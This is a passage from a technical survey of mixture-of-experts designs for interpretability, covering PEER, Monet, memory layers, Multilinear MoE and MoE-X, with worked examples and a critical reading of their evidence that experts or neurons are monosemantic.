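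A large pool of experts is also wasted if the router never selects most of them. Lample and colleagues used query batch normalization, which rescales each component of the query by its average and spread across a training batch. In a memory with about a million entries, this raised the share of entries in use from 25.8% to 80.3% and lowered perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0. Normalization made less difference in PEER, which used 99.8% of its million experts without it and 100% with it.

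Normalization spread use more evenly across the experts. PEER's unevenness score, which is zero when all experts are used equally, fell from 1.52 to 1.06. This is roughly equivalent to going from 229,000 equally used experts to 363,000. Perplexity barely changed, from 20.73 to 20.64. An expert counts as used if even one token in the test data selects it, so full usage is not evidence that each expert has a distinct function.

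### What the design implies for interpretability

PEER was an efficiency paper and did not test interpretability. Its stated reasons for wanting many experts were scaling and lifelong learning, in which a model keeps adding experts as new data arrives. (Yang and colleagues later included PEER in their tests on chess.)

PEER's design simplifies the question because each expert is a single neuron, so claims about experts and claims about neurons coincide. An extra neuron also adds almost no computation, which brings PEER close to the limiting case in which Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to lose its advantage. But the experts need a lot of storage. In a model with a residual stream of 1,024 entries, a million experts take up about 2.1 billion parameters in one layer. Monet reduces this storage by building its experts from shared halves.

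But the design doesn't force each neuron to represent one concept. The layer adds up the outputs of 128 neurons, so it can still spread a feature across several of them. The experiments also replaced only one layer, so even perfectly interpretable experts would have left the rest of the model as hard to interpret as before.

The claim about routing remains separate, because an expert contributes much only when its key matches the query and its vector uᵢ matches the token. For example, the router might select an expert mainly on legal text while the expert's neuron responds to numbers, so the expert would act on numbers in legal text. Someone who examined only the routing, or only the neuron, would mislabel it.

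Small experts may also divide concepts more finely than a person would. With 128 of 1,048,576 experts active, the average expert runs on one token in 8,192. If 5% of tokens were in French, it would take about 400 average experts to have one active on every French token. Heavily used experts could cover more, but a common property like French would probably still be split among many experts, each perhaps limited to a narrower kind of French text.

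In *Wonderful Matrices*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise the opposite possibility, that many of PEER's experts store the same general knowledge. They argue that each expert needs some common knowledge to process its tokens, and add shared parameters to hold it. They inferred this redundancy from the training loss and did not examine the experts. If they are right, the most accurate label for many experts might be the same, or as vague as "general knowledge of English".

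### What do retrieved memories contain?

Since PEER, product keys have mostly spread through memory layers, which retrieve stored vectors instead of neurons. Berges and colleagues scaled memory layers to 64 million entries and 128 billion parameters, with the largest gains on factual questions. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a version that keeps updating its keys and values while the model is in use. *UltraMemV2* (2025) reports that models with a memory layer in every block match strong MoE models with eight experts. It also finds that retrieving more entries per token helps more than enlarging the pool, but someone trying to interpret the model would then have more entries to account for on each token.

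*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest look at what such entries hold. The researchers wanted to teach a model new facts without erasing old ones. Their model had a memory of a million entries in one middle layer. For each of a set of trivia facts, they identified the entries that the model retrieved both for every paraphrase of the fact and for the question about it. This core set typically contained 100 to 500 entries. For the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, it contained 169, although updating 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

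A fact is therefore not stored in a single slot. The core set may also include slots that aren't specific to the fact. The paraphrases and the question all mention *Rising Damp* and a cat, so slots for those words would be in the core set whatever the fact was, as would slots that help with grammar in general.

Indirect evidence suggests that some slots are fairly specific. Lin and colleagues updated only the slots that the model retrieved often for the new fact and rarely on ordinary text. After 1,000 facts, the model's score on a different set of questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the parameters of an ordinary model. Choosing the same number of slots by frequency alone caused more forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds another way to select slots but relies on the same assumption, that some hold generic knowledge and others are specific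 to a task. Neither approach involves checking everything that activates a given slot, which a claim of monosemanticity would require.

Other researchers have examined whether memory slots distinguish the senses of a word. In *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026), the current token determines a small group of slots, and a learned gate uses the context to choose among them. Li and colleagues compared 670 pairs of sentences in which the same word had either the same sense or different senses. At 117 of the 144 places in the model where a gate operates, the choice of slots differed more, on average, when the senses differed. This is evidence that the choice among one word's slots is related to the word's sense, but it doesn't establish what any slot contributes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that only interventions could show whether the behavior improves the model's answers. *MoVE* (2026) reports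 a similar pattern in a few example words. Its router separated the noun "watch" from the verb even in short sentences, but often needed a full paragraph to separate two meanings of the same noun.

*Lngram v2* (2026) labels its memory codes and tests the effect of removing the memory's output. Its dictionary lists 33,065 labeled groups of related words and phrases for 32,585 codes, or about one group per code. The labels cover only representative groups, however, so a code may have other uses. In the test, the model chose between two senses of a word with and without the memory's output at one layer. Keeping the output raised the correct answer's lead by an average of 0.0164 logits (the model's raw scores), which would move an evenly balanced choice from 50% to about 50.4%.

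## How does Monet build 262,144 experts per layer, and are they separate experts?

PEER can search a million experts with little compute, but storing them takes a lot of memory. With a residual stream of 2,048 entries, each single-neuron expert needs 4,096 parameters, so a million of them need about 4.3 billion in one layer. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculate that a language model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion parameters to have such a pool in every layer.

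Unlike PEER, Monet was designed for interpretability from the start. It has 262,144 experts in every feed-forward layer but stores none of them whole. Each layer keeps two lists of 512 parts, and every pairing of a part from the first list with one from the second forms an expert (512 × 512 = 262,144). PEER already builds its experts' keys by pairing entries from two lists, and Monet builds its experts' weights the same way.

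### Joining any bottom to any top

The simpler version of Monet, horizontal decomposition, cuts an expert between its two weight matrices. The first list holds bottom parts, which read the token, and the second holds top parts, which write to the residual stream. Expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to bottom part i, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to top part j, and σ is ReLU followed by squaring. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each expert has 16 neurons, so claims about experts and claims about neurons no longer coincide as they do in PEER.

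The two lists contain 2 × 512 × 16 × 2,048 weights, or about 33.6 million per layer. Storing 262,144 separate experts of the same size would take 17.2 billion, 512 times as many. Quadrupling the number of experts only doubles the number of parts, so storage grows with the square root of the number of experts.

The router in this model has eight heads. Each head scores the two lists separately and converts each set of scores into gates that add up to 1, most of which are zero. If pᵢ is the gate of bottom part i and qⱼ is the gate of top part j, the gate of expert (i, j) is their product, pᵢqⱼ. Monet keeps all the candidate pairs, whereas PEER keeps only the best k of its k² pairs. Training adds small penalties for using the parts unevenly and for gates that don't clearly favor one part.

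### Reordering the sums

Even with shared parts, running 262,144 experts one by one would be far too slow. The layer avoids this because the sum over pairs splits into two shorter sums. For one head,

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼ [Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ] = (Σⱼ qⱼVⱼ) (Σᵢ pᵢ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ)) + Σⱼ qⱼcⱼ

Suppose there are two bottom parts with gates of 0.7 and 0.3, and two top parts with gates of 0.6 and 0.4. Each bottom part has a single neuron, and the activations are 2 and 4. The top parts write in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pairing them gives four experts with gates of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, whose weighted outputs add up to (1.56, 1.04). The layer gets the same answer without computing any single expert's output, by blending the activations first (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6) and multiplying the result by the blended direction (0.6, 0.4).

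The reordering also reduces the number of gates the layer needs for each token from 262,144 to 1,024 per head. But the layer still runs all 512 bottom parts and all 512 top parts on every token and multiplies most of the results by zero. Park and colleagues calculate that the 1.4B model performs about 8% more operations than the dense model of matching size. Monet therefore lacks the computational savings that normally motivate an MoE layer.

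Monet also has no more neurons than a typical dense layer. Its 512 bottom parts contain 8,192 neurons in total, the usual four for each entry of the residual stream. The argument that extra stored neurons reduce superposition therefore doesn't apply to Monet, so if its experts are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons, the gates must be the reason.

### Left and right halves

Vertical decomposition cuts each expert lengthwise. A left part supplies half of the expert's neurons and writes to the first half of the residual stream's entries, while a right part supplies the other neurons and writes to the remaining entries. Each half of the output draws on all the neurons. If hᵢ stands for the activations of left part i and kⱼ for those of right part j, then, leaving out constants, expert (i, j) writes

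- first half: Aᵢhᵢ + Bᵢkⱼ
- second half: Cⱼhᵢ + Dⱼkⱼ

The matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ belong to the left part, and Cⱼ and Dⱼ to the right part. This version has the same number of parameters as the horizontal one, and a similar reordering makes the sum practical to compute.

### How much accuracy does it cost?

Park and colleagues trained both versions at three sizes, along with Llama-style dense models, on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In the five-shot tests, the prompt included five solved examples.

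| Size (dense / Monet) | Test | Dense | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | Zero-shot | 0.463 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | Zero-shot | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.478 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | Zero-shot | 0.520 | 0.503 | 0.511 |
| 770M / 850M | Five-shot | 0.492 | 0.466 | 0.485 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | Five-shot | 0.518 | 0.487 | 0.510 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | Five-shot | 0.567 | 0.535 | 0.550 |

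The paper calls this performance competitive, which seems fair for the vertical version. But the dense model had the higher average in every row, even though Monet had 8% to 10% more parameters. The vertical version trailed by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, with the largest gap in the five-shot test of the largest models. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the gap grows with scale.

OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, had an average zero-shot score of 0.502 after 100 billion tokens, compared with 0.478 for the vertical 1.4B Monet. The two models were trained on different data, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much performance Monet loses by not having more parameters than a dense model.

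The paper doesn't explain why the vertical version does better. One possible reason is that, in the horizontal version, everything the bottom parts compute passes through 16 blended numbers per head, or 128 in total. In the vertical version, the terms Aᵢhᵢ and Dⱼkⱼ avoid this bottleneck because each part's activations go through that part's own output matrix.

### What do the experts respond to?

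The evidence that Monet's experts are monosemantic consists mainly of lists of tokens. For each expert they present, Park and colleagues list the tokens from a collection of web text or code that had the highest gate values for that expert, with a few words of context. The ten tokens for expert 73,329 all come from the names of U.S. states, including "Va." and "Nevada". Park and colleagues label expert 81,396 in the largest model "Electromagnetism", and its tokens are nearly all pieces of "Maxwell" and "Einstein".

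To argue that experts respond to meaning rather than spelling, the paper contrasts two experts that both respond to the token "Bay". Expert 54,136 responds to it in "Bayesian" and "Bayes Theorem". This supports the argument because the model reads from left to right and has not yet seen "esian" when it processes "Bay", so the router must be using the earlier context. Expert 48,936 is less convincing. The paper labels it "Bay Areas", but seven of its ten top tokens are "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". "Regional public bodies" might be a better label, though even that would not cover "Bay Area" very well.

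The paper gives no rule for choosing which experts to show and no estimate of how many of the 262,144 are as clear as these. Its appendix lists more experts by academic field, and some of them look mixed. A "Biology" expert responds to "tortoise", "tortilla" and "tortured", and to text about extinction. An "Economics" expert responds to "Obamacare" and to words that begin with "Ins", such as "Insider", "Insulate" and "Inspector Morse". A "Math" expert responds to centimeters, half-millions and graphic design. These experts seem to respond to a token's spelling at least as much as its meaning.

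The automated descriptions are even weaker evidence. Park and colleagues averaged the embeddings (input vectors) of the tokens that activated an expert, put the average in place of a word, and asked a chat version of Monet what the word meant. One expert responded to the end of the word "cartilage" in all eight printed examples. The model's four descriptions include a "protective membrane" and the outer layer of cells in animals, plants and fungi, but none mentions cartilage. They are roughly related to it, and a reader who already knew the answer would probably accept them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated these descriptions only qualitatively, so there is no automated interpretability score to compare with those of other designs.

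To save parameters, the models compute gates once and reuse them for four consecutive layers. An entry such as "Group 5, expert 147,040" therefore refers to four networks, each with its own weights, that always run together. The token lists show when the router selects all four, but not what any of them adds to the residual stream.

### Shared weights in other designs

Like Monet, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* creates many experts from a small number of weights, and its image classifiers became less polysemantic as the number of experts rose. It uses factorization, which writes a large table of weights as a product of smaller ones. In its simplest form, the layer has R pairs of input and output patterns, which all the experts share. For each pair, the layer measures how strongly the token matches the input pattern and writes the output pattern in proportion. An expert's only private weights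 are R numbers that set how strongly it uses each pair.

With N experts, an input of width I and an output of width O, this takes R(N + I + O) weights instead of N × I × O. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 with 256 experts per block, the feed-forward layers need 57 million parameters instead of 14.5 billion. A second form, the tensor ring, leaves each expert only a 4 × 4 table of numbers of its own per weight matrix. The router uses a variant of softmax that can set gates to exactly zero, rather than picking a fixed number of experts, and training needed no load-balancing loss. The language models had validation losses of 2.886 and 2.893, close to the 2.876 of a dense model of equal size.

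The paper is also more open than Monet's about how it selected examples. The main text shows four hand-picked experts from the language model, including one for compound adjectives and one for equality and comparison operators, but the appendix shows the first 12 experts of one layer in numerical order. Most of these have a visible theme, and some respond to several themes. In another test, the researchers added an expert's vector to the model's activations and steered its writing toward topics such as the weather or police violence. They say that they hand-picked these successes and that many other experts had no recognizable effect.

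Sharing weights also limits what an expert can do. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. In the simplest factorized form, an expert's rank can't exceed R, and in a horizontal Monet expert with 16 neurons it can't exceed 16. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit with a layer called Mixture of Decoders, trained to imitate a feed-forward layer of a finished model. All its experts share one output matrix D, and each expert rescales D's output with its own set of factors, one per entry. Rescaling leaves the rank unchanged as long as no factor is zero, so every expert can have the full rank of D. The paper's layers have up to 86,015 experts, but these still aren't independent, because they differ only in how they rescale the same output.

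### Experts with no weights of their own

These designs differ in how much of an expert belongs to it alone.

| Design | Weights that belong to one expert |
|---|---|
| PEER, width 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Mixture of Decoders | One per entry of the output |
| Multilinear, simplest form | R per weight matrix |
| Multilinear, tensor ring | 16 per weight matrix |
| Monet | None |

(The table leaves out the weights that the router uses to choose experts.)

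The main objection to saying that Monet has 262,144 experts per layer is that none of them has weights of its own. Each bottom part belongs to 512 experts, and so does each top part, so retraining expert (i, j) also changes the 1,022 others that share a part with it.

The experts' behavior is not independent either. In the horizontal version, experts (1, 1) and (1, 2) receive identical activations from bottom part 1 and differ only in which top part turns them into output. By comparing the two experts' outputs over many tokens, one can find a fixed rule that converts the output of top part 1 into that of top part 2. Applying the same rule to the output of expert (2, 1) gives the output of expert (2, 2) exactly. This works if top part 1 preserves all 16 activations and the activations vary in every dimension, as they normally would after training. Any three experts at the corners of a rectangle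 in the grid therefore determine the fourth, so one full row and one full column, 1,023 experts in all, determine the other 261,121.

The experts in the vertical version, which performed better, depend on each other in a different way. The term Aᵢhᵢ is the same whichever right part joins left part i, so when the layer adds up the pairs, the gates of the right parts sum to 1 and drop out of this term. The gates of the left parts drop out of Dⱼkⱼ in the same way. Half of the output terms therefore behave like an MoE layer with 1,024 experts, and the other half depends on the pairing.

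The gates have a similar structure. In the earlier example, 0.42 × 0.12 equals 0.28 × 0.18, and the same equality holds for every rectangle within a head. If one head gives positive gates to experts (1, 1) and (2, 2), it must also run (1, 2) and (2, 1), whether or not they help. Using several heads loosens this restriction, since one head can run only (1, 1) while another runs only (2, 2), but Monet has just eight heads. The published code, dmis-lab's *Monet* (2024), includes an example that counts the experts with a combined gate above 0.01 for each token in "City and County of San Francisco". The counts range from 11 for "of" to 102 for "County". For "County", the average head was therefore running at least a dozen pairs, some of which may have run only because of this restriction.

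This affects how strong the token lists are as evidence. Suppose the gate of part i is high on 2% of tokens and the gate of part j is high on an unrelated 2%. Both are high on only 0.04% of tokens, and those tokens top the pair's list. The list may look narrow and coherent only because it is the overlap of two broader sets, even if neither part has a clear meaning and their combination does nothing special.

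### Can a pair have a meaning of its own?

The best argument for treating them as separate experts is that a unit can have a distinct function without having private weights. A horizontal expert's output is a product of what its bottom part detects and how its top part writes, not a sum of their contributions. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* describes a version of its own layer with two sets of gates, and interprets the product of the gates as an "and". If a bottom part handled legal text and a top part handled French, their pair would be specific to French legal text, so it would make sense to label the pair separately. A researcher can also set one pair's gate to zero after the multiplication and leave the other pairs running, which is how Park and colleagues remove knowledge.

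A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a later project that builds on PEER and Monet, warns that two units might mean "dog" and "cat" when active separately but "bird" when active together. Someone who labeled each unit separately would miss the third meaning. In Monet, the combination at least has its own number, so a researcher can look up the tokens on which it is active.

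The reply shows that pairs could be meaningful units, but whether they are has to be tested. If an expert's topic depends on its individual parts, experts that share a part should have related topics, and a list of 1,024 labels, one per part, would describe the layer better than 262,144. If the topic depends on the specific pair, the 512 experts that share a part could all have unrelated topics.

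The published examples allow a very small test of whether experts that share a part also share a topic. In the code from dmis-lab, expert number n is the pair (i, j) for which n = 512i + j, counting from zero. If the paper numbers its experts the same way, its two "Psychology" experts, 29,260 and 110,156, are the pairs (57, 76) and (215, 76). They belong to the same group of layers and share part 76 of the second list. Two random experts would share a part only about once in 256 cases. One of the "Psychology" experts responds mostly to words that begin with "psycho-", and the other to childcare, marriage therapists and couples counselors, which suggests that part 76 contributes to the topic.

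Other examples point the other way. In the code-trained model, one group contains two Python experts and two C++ experts, and neither pair shares a part. Expert 283, the mixed "Math" expert, shares part 0 of the first list with the chat model's expert 51, which responds to "Expertise" and "scholarship". The chat model kept the original router weights fixed during its extra training, so the numbers should still correspond. These two experts have no obvious topic in common, which is to be expected if meaning depends on the pair of parts, but also if part 0 is polysemantic.

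A proper test would label every expert in a few complete rows and columns and check how well the labels of the parts predict the labels of the pairs. *Interpretable by Construction* plans a related test of whether the joint activity of experts that often run together carries more meanings than their separate activity would predict. It also gives each expert separate weights, so the objection about shared parts doesn't apply. Its experts specialize in broad domains such as code and biomedical text, but according to the report, individual experts have not yet been shown to be monosemantic.

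## What follows from treating an MoE layer as one wide, sparse network?

Monet and PEER are designed to have very large numbers of experts. Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to be interpretable, which is also the goal of Monet, but they gave it only eight experts per layer. They treat the whole layer as a single wide network in which most neurons are off, and they interpret the neurons instead of the experts.

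### Joining the experts together

If zⱼ is the list of activations in expert j and Vⱼ is the expert's output matrix, the expert outputs Vⱼzⱼ and the layer outputs the sum of gⱼVⱼzⱼ. The gate gⱼ is a single number, so multiplying the activations by it has the same effect as multiplying the output. Setting the M output matrices side by side and stacking the scaled activations into one long list gives

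y = Σⱼ gⱼVⱼzⱼ = [V₁ V₂ … V_M] (g₁z₁, g₂z₂, …, g_M z_M) = Vz

Suppose a layer has three experts with two neurons each. The router selects experts 1 and 3 with gates of 0.6 and 0.4, and their activations are (2, 0) and (1, 5). The long list is then z = (1.2, 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 2). The second entry is zero because ReLU switched off a neuron in expert 1. The third and fourth are zero because expert 2 didn't run, and these are the only zeros that the MoE layer guarantees.

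Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) had already derived this identity in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* to compare efficient designs. They describe each design by how many neurons switch on and off together and by how the layer selects them. Neurons switch individually in a product-key memory and in groups of thousands in a standard MoE layer. Conversely, Boix-Adsera (2025) found in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* that sparse MoE layers can closely approximate the dense feed-forward layers of trained language models.

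The identity is exact, but unlike in an ordinary MLP, a neuron's response to a token depends on the router as well as the neuron's own input weights. The router can rescale the neuron, or silence it even when its weights match the token, so it partly determines what the neuron appears to respond to. Yang and colleagues include this effect by scoring the scaled activations in z.

Treating an MoE layer as one wide, sparse network means that an expert doesn't have to stand for one concept to be interpretable. The chess version of MoE-X has eight experts with 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 neurons in total, and runs two experts at a time. If each neuron has a clear meaning, the neurons within an expert don't need to be related. The layer also addresses a problem that Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger left open, because it adds neurons without the computation they would need in a dense model.

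### Measuring neurons against a chessboard

Yang and colleagues first tested whether width and sparsity help. They trained small GPT-2-style models on records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with each character as a token. The models are given only the moves, but they need to track the position to predict legal ones, so a researcher can compare each neuron's activations with the true state of the board.

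*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two measures for sparse autoencoders. They use a list of board-state properties, which are yes-or-no facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 properties. A neuron counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.

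Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property. If the knight is on f3 in 100 positions and a neuron is active in 80 positions, including 72 of those 100, the neuron's precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.72, which gives an F1 score of 0.8. Coverage is the average, over all 768 properties, of the best F1 score that any neuron achieves.

Reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from the neurons together. The researcher uses 1,000 games to find every neuron that detects some property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, the researcher predicts that a property holds whenever at least one of the neurons found for it is on. The score is the average F1 of the predicted boards. The neuron in the example would not qualify, since its precision is 0.9.

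For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues' best SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, and SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01. Linear probes, which have access to the labels and can combine all the activations, scored 0.98 on both. So almost all the information is present in the model, and the measures show how much of it individual units make available.

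Neither measure fully captures monosemanticity. Coverage uses at most one neuron per property, so in a layer with 16,384 neurons it ignores at least 95% of them. Reconstruction can reward a neuron that activates only for one common arrangement of pieces, because that neuron precisely predicts every piece in the arrangement. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, the results also depend on which properties the researchers chose.

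### Width and sparsity in dense models

In the preliminary study, Yang and colleagues varied the width of the residual stream and the number of neurons per layer. Increasing either one raised coverage, but adding neurons raised it more for a given increase in model size. The widest model, with 8,192 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 512 entries, reached a coverage of 0.53. A model with a quarter as many neurons, plus an SAE with 4,096 latents, had a similar total number of parameters and reached 0.45.

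Some of that advantage may come from having twice as many units to choose from. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that larger SAE dictionaries scored higher. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a related result: in models with mostly zero weights, increasing size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. The paper measures interpretability by how small a part of the model suffices for a task, so having more units to choose from can't explain this result.

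Yang and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity by replacing GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lets small negative values through, with either ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest activations. Sparser activations usually raised coverage, particularly in larger models, but the sparsest setting was not always the best. They also tried penalizing activations during training, but this was hard to tune and barely reduced the number of active neurons.

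### ReLU experts and sparsity-aware routing

One of the two changes MoE-X makes to a standard MoE layer is to use ReLU in the experts, so many neurons are exactly zero even when their expert runs. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore groups MoE-X with designs that enforce sparsity inside experts.

The other change is to the router, which selects the experts that it expects to switch on the fewest neurons. Counting active neurons directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from summary statistics of each expert's input weights. For each entry i of the residual stream, it takes the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of the weights that the expert's neurons give to that entry. If those weights follow a normal distribution and are independent, a neuron's input before ReLU is also normally distributed, with

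mean m = Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ and variance s² = Σᵢ σᵢ²xᵢ²

The probability that this input is positive is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with D neurons should therefore switch on about D × Φ(m/s) of them.

Suppose a token has two entries, x = (1, 2), and there are three experts with 2,048 neurons each. In every expert, the weights have variance 0.36 for the first entry and 0.16 for the second, so s² = 0.36 × 1² + 0.16 × 2² = 1.

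| Expert | Mean weights | m | Chance a neuron is on | Expected active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.5, −0.25) | −1.0 | 0.159 | 325 |
| B | (0.1, −0.05) | 0 | 0.500 | 1,024 |
| C | (−0.2, −0.15) | −0.5 | 0.309 | 632 |

A router that picks two experts would choose A and C. Each expert's score is 1 − 2Φ(m/s), which gives 0.68 for A and 0.38 for C, and the softmax turns these into gates of 0.57 and 0.43. Because the scores always lie between −1 and 1, neither of two selected experts can have a gate above 0.88, whereas a standard router can give nearly all the weight to one. (The paper's formula for the implemented router divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which may be a slip in the notation.)

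The estimate worked well in practice, even though trained weights need not follow a normal distribution. Across 5,000 sentences, the router's scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the actual number of active neurons. The router has no weights of its own, so training can raise an expert's score only by changing the expert's input weights to make its activations sparser. With ReLU experts, an average of about 313 of the 4,096 neurons in the two running experts were active under standard routing, compared with 166 under the new rule.

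The expert with the fewest active neurons may not be the right one for a token, since an expert with nothing relevant to contribute might also have few. Liu and colleagues proposed almost the opposite approach in Avg-K, a router that computes the same mean m and selects the experts with the highest m. In their language models, this gave a perplexity of 14.80 on the Pile, compared with 16.45 for a standard Switch layer. MoE-X nevertheless predicts chess moves about as well as a Switch layer, perhaps because its experts adapt to its routing rule as they train. MoE-X's rule does make the router's choice less informative, because it depends on an expected number of active neurons and not directly on what the token is about.

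### Where the improvement comes from

Every model in the main chess comparison had the same number of active parameters. The dense models had 4,096 neurons per layer, and the Switch and MoE-X models ran two of eight experts, each with 2,048 neurons. GEGLU and SoLU are alternative activation functions that earlier researchers proposed partly for interpretability. Lower is better for loss, and higher is better for the other two measures.

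| Model | Reconstruction | Coverage | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.734 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| Dense, GELU (GPT-2) | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.581 | 0.312 | 0.215 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.528 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.482 | 0.283 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.426 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.394 | 0.255 | 0.209 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.343 | 0.306 | 0.216 |

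MoE-X scored best on both interpretability measures, but the Switch layer nearly matched its coverage without being designed for interpretability. This fits Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in ordinary experts are less polysemantic than those in dense layers. The ablation adds the two changes separately to show what each contributed.

| ReLU experts | Sparsity-aware router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
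|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| No | Yes | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Yes | No | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU alone accounted for 0.095 of the 0.106 gain in reconstruction, and adding the router to ReLU experts contributed the remaining 0.011. Each change on its own slightly lowered coverage, and the two together raised it by only 0.004. Yang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the router's contribution and the gain in coverage could both be due to chance.

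The pattern probably arises because neurons that activate less often tend to be more precise. Reconstruction requires precision and can combine several neurons that each detect a property in different positions. Coverage needs one neuron to detect the property everywhere, so added precision helps it less. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, contrary to the general trend in the preliminary study, and the paper doesn't explain why.

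Counting nonzero activations understates how sparse experts without ReLU are. Yang and colleagues report that replacing ReLU with GELU in MoE-X raised the count from about 166 to 4,091, but GELU's output is almost never exactly zero, so the count includes activations that are very small. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) finds that most activations inside the experts of ordinary MoE language models are close to zero. Removing up to 60% of the parameters in the active experts, starting with those that had the weakest activations, had little effect on performance. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) finds that activations in MoE experts are about as sparse as those in dense models.

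Cheng and colleagues also built a model that keeps only the strongest neurons within each selected expert. It matched a standard MoE model while using half as many active parameters in its MoE layers. This is another way to make experts sparse, but Cheng and colleagues tested only the model's performance, so it isn't known whether its neurons are easier to interpret.

### A head start from a dense model

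How Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X had a larger effect than either design change. They used upcycling, which starts the experts from the weights of a trained dense model. They chose it because an expert processes only a quarter of the tokens when the model runs two of its eight experts per token, and because coverage kept rising during training after the loss leveled off. They also trained a version from scratch and gave the dense model extra training for comparison.

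| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, upcycled | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Upcycling raised reconstruction by 0.183, more than ReLU and the new router combined. Without upcycling, MoE-X had slightly higher coverage than the dense model trained for longer, but slightly lower reconstruction. The paper mentions upcycling only for MoE-X, but the Switch model probably had it too, since its scores are identical to those of the ablation model without ReLU or the new router.

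The number of neurons also complicates the comparison between Switch and the dense model. The Switch layer stores four times as many, so coverage is computed from four times as many candidates for each property. Adding neurons is the point of the design, so the comparison isn't exactly unfair, but part of the gain could come from having more neurons to choose from rather than from individual neurons being cleaner. Comparing the distribution of scores across all the neurons would help to separate the two effects.

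The scores from the preliminary study are hard to reconcile with these results. The dense model with 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.428 for MoE-X, which activates 4,096 of its 16,384 neurons. If the scores are comparable, a dense layer with twice as many active neurons did better on this measure. Yang and colleagues report that, at several sizes, MoE-X beats dense models of equal active size, especially on reconstruction, but they don't discuss the discrepancy.

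### Results on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained language models of two sizes on web text. The table gives their perplexities (lower is better) on four collections.

| Model | LAMBADA | OpenWebText | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32.71 | 22.83 | 44.36 | 49.89 |
| Switch small | 27.63 | 18.36 | 38.90 | 45.22 |
| MoE-X small | 28.11 | 19.42 | 42.58 | 43.80 |
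| GPT-2 medium | 24.31 | 17.19 | 35.70 | 37.87 |
| Switch medium | 20.82 | 15.43 | 34.71 | 35.41 |
| MoE-X medium | 21.34 | 14.78 | 35.16 | 35.01 |

MoE-X performed about as well as Switch, so its changes did little harm. Both outperformed GPT-2, but they also use more active parameters per token. The small MoE models use 180 million, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 small, and the medium ones use 555 million, compared with 354 million for GPT-2 medium.

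Yang and colleagues computed an automated interpretability score for 1,000 randomly chosen neurons. The scorer had to use a neuron's description to identify which of 200 passages had activated it. The 100 activating passages were drawn equally from each tenth of the neuron's activation range, which makes the test harder than one that uses only the strongest activations. The small MoE-X model matched an SAE trained on GPT-2 small on this score. Yang and colleagues ran the ablation only on chess, so the separate effects of ReLU and the router on text remain unknown.

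The printed examples support the decision to interpret neurons instead of experts. In expert 2, one neuron responds to times of day, another to hyphenated words and a third to repeated punctuation marks. Expert 6 has neurons for the capitals in acronyms, for parentheses and for contractions such as "can't". Each neuron has a simple description, but neither expert has an obvious theme. The chess model may be more organized at the expert level. In a two-dimensional map of its neurons' input weights, the neurons of four of the eight experts formed clusters, though Yang and colleagues didn't measure how distinct those clusters were.

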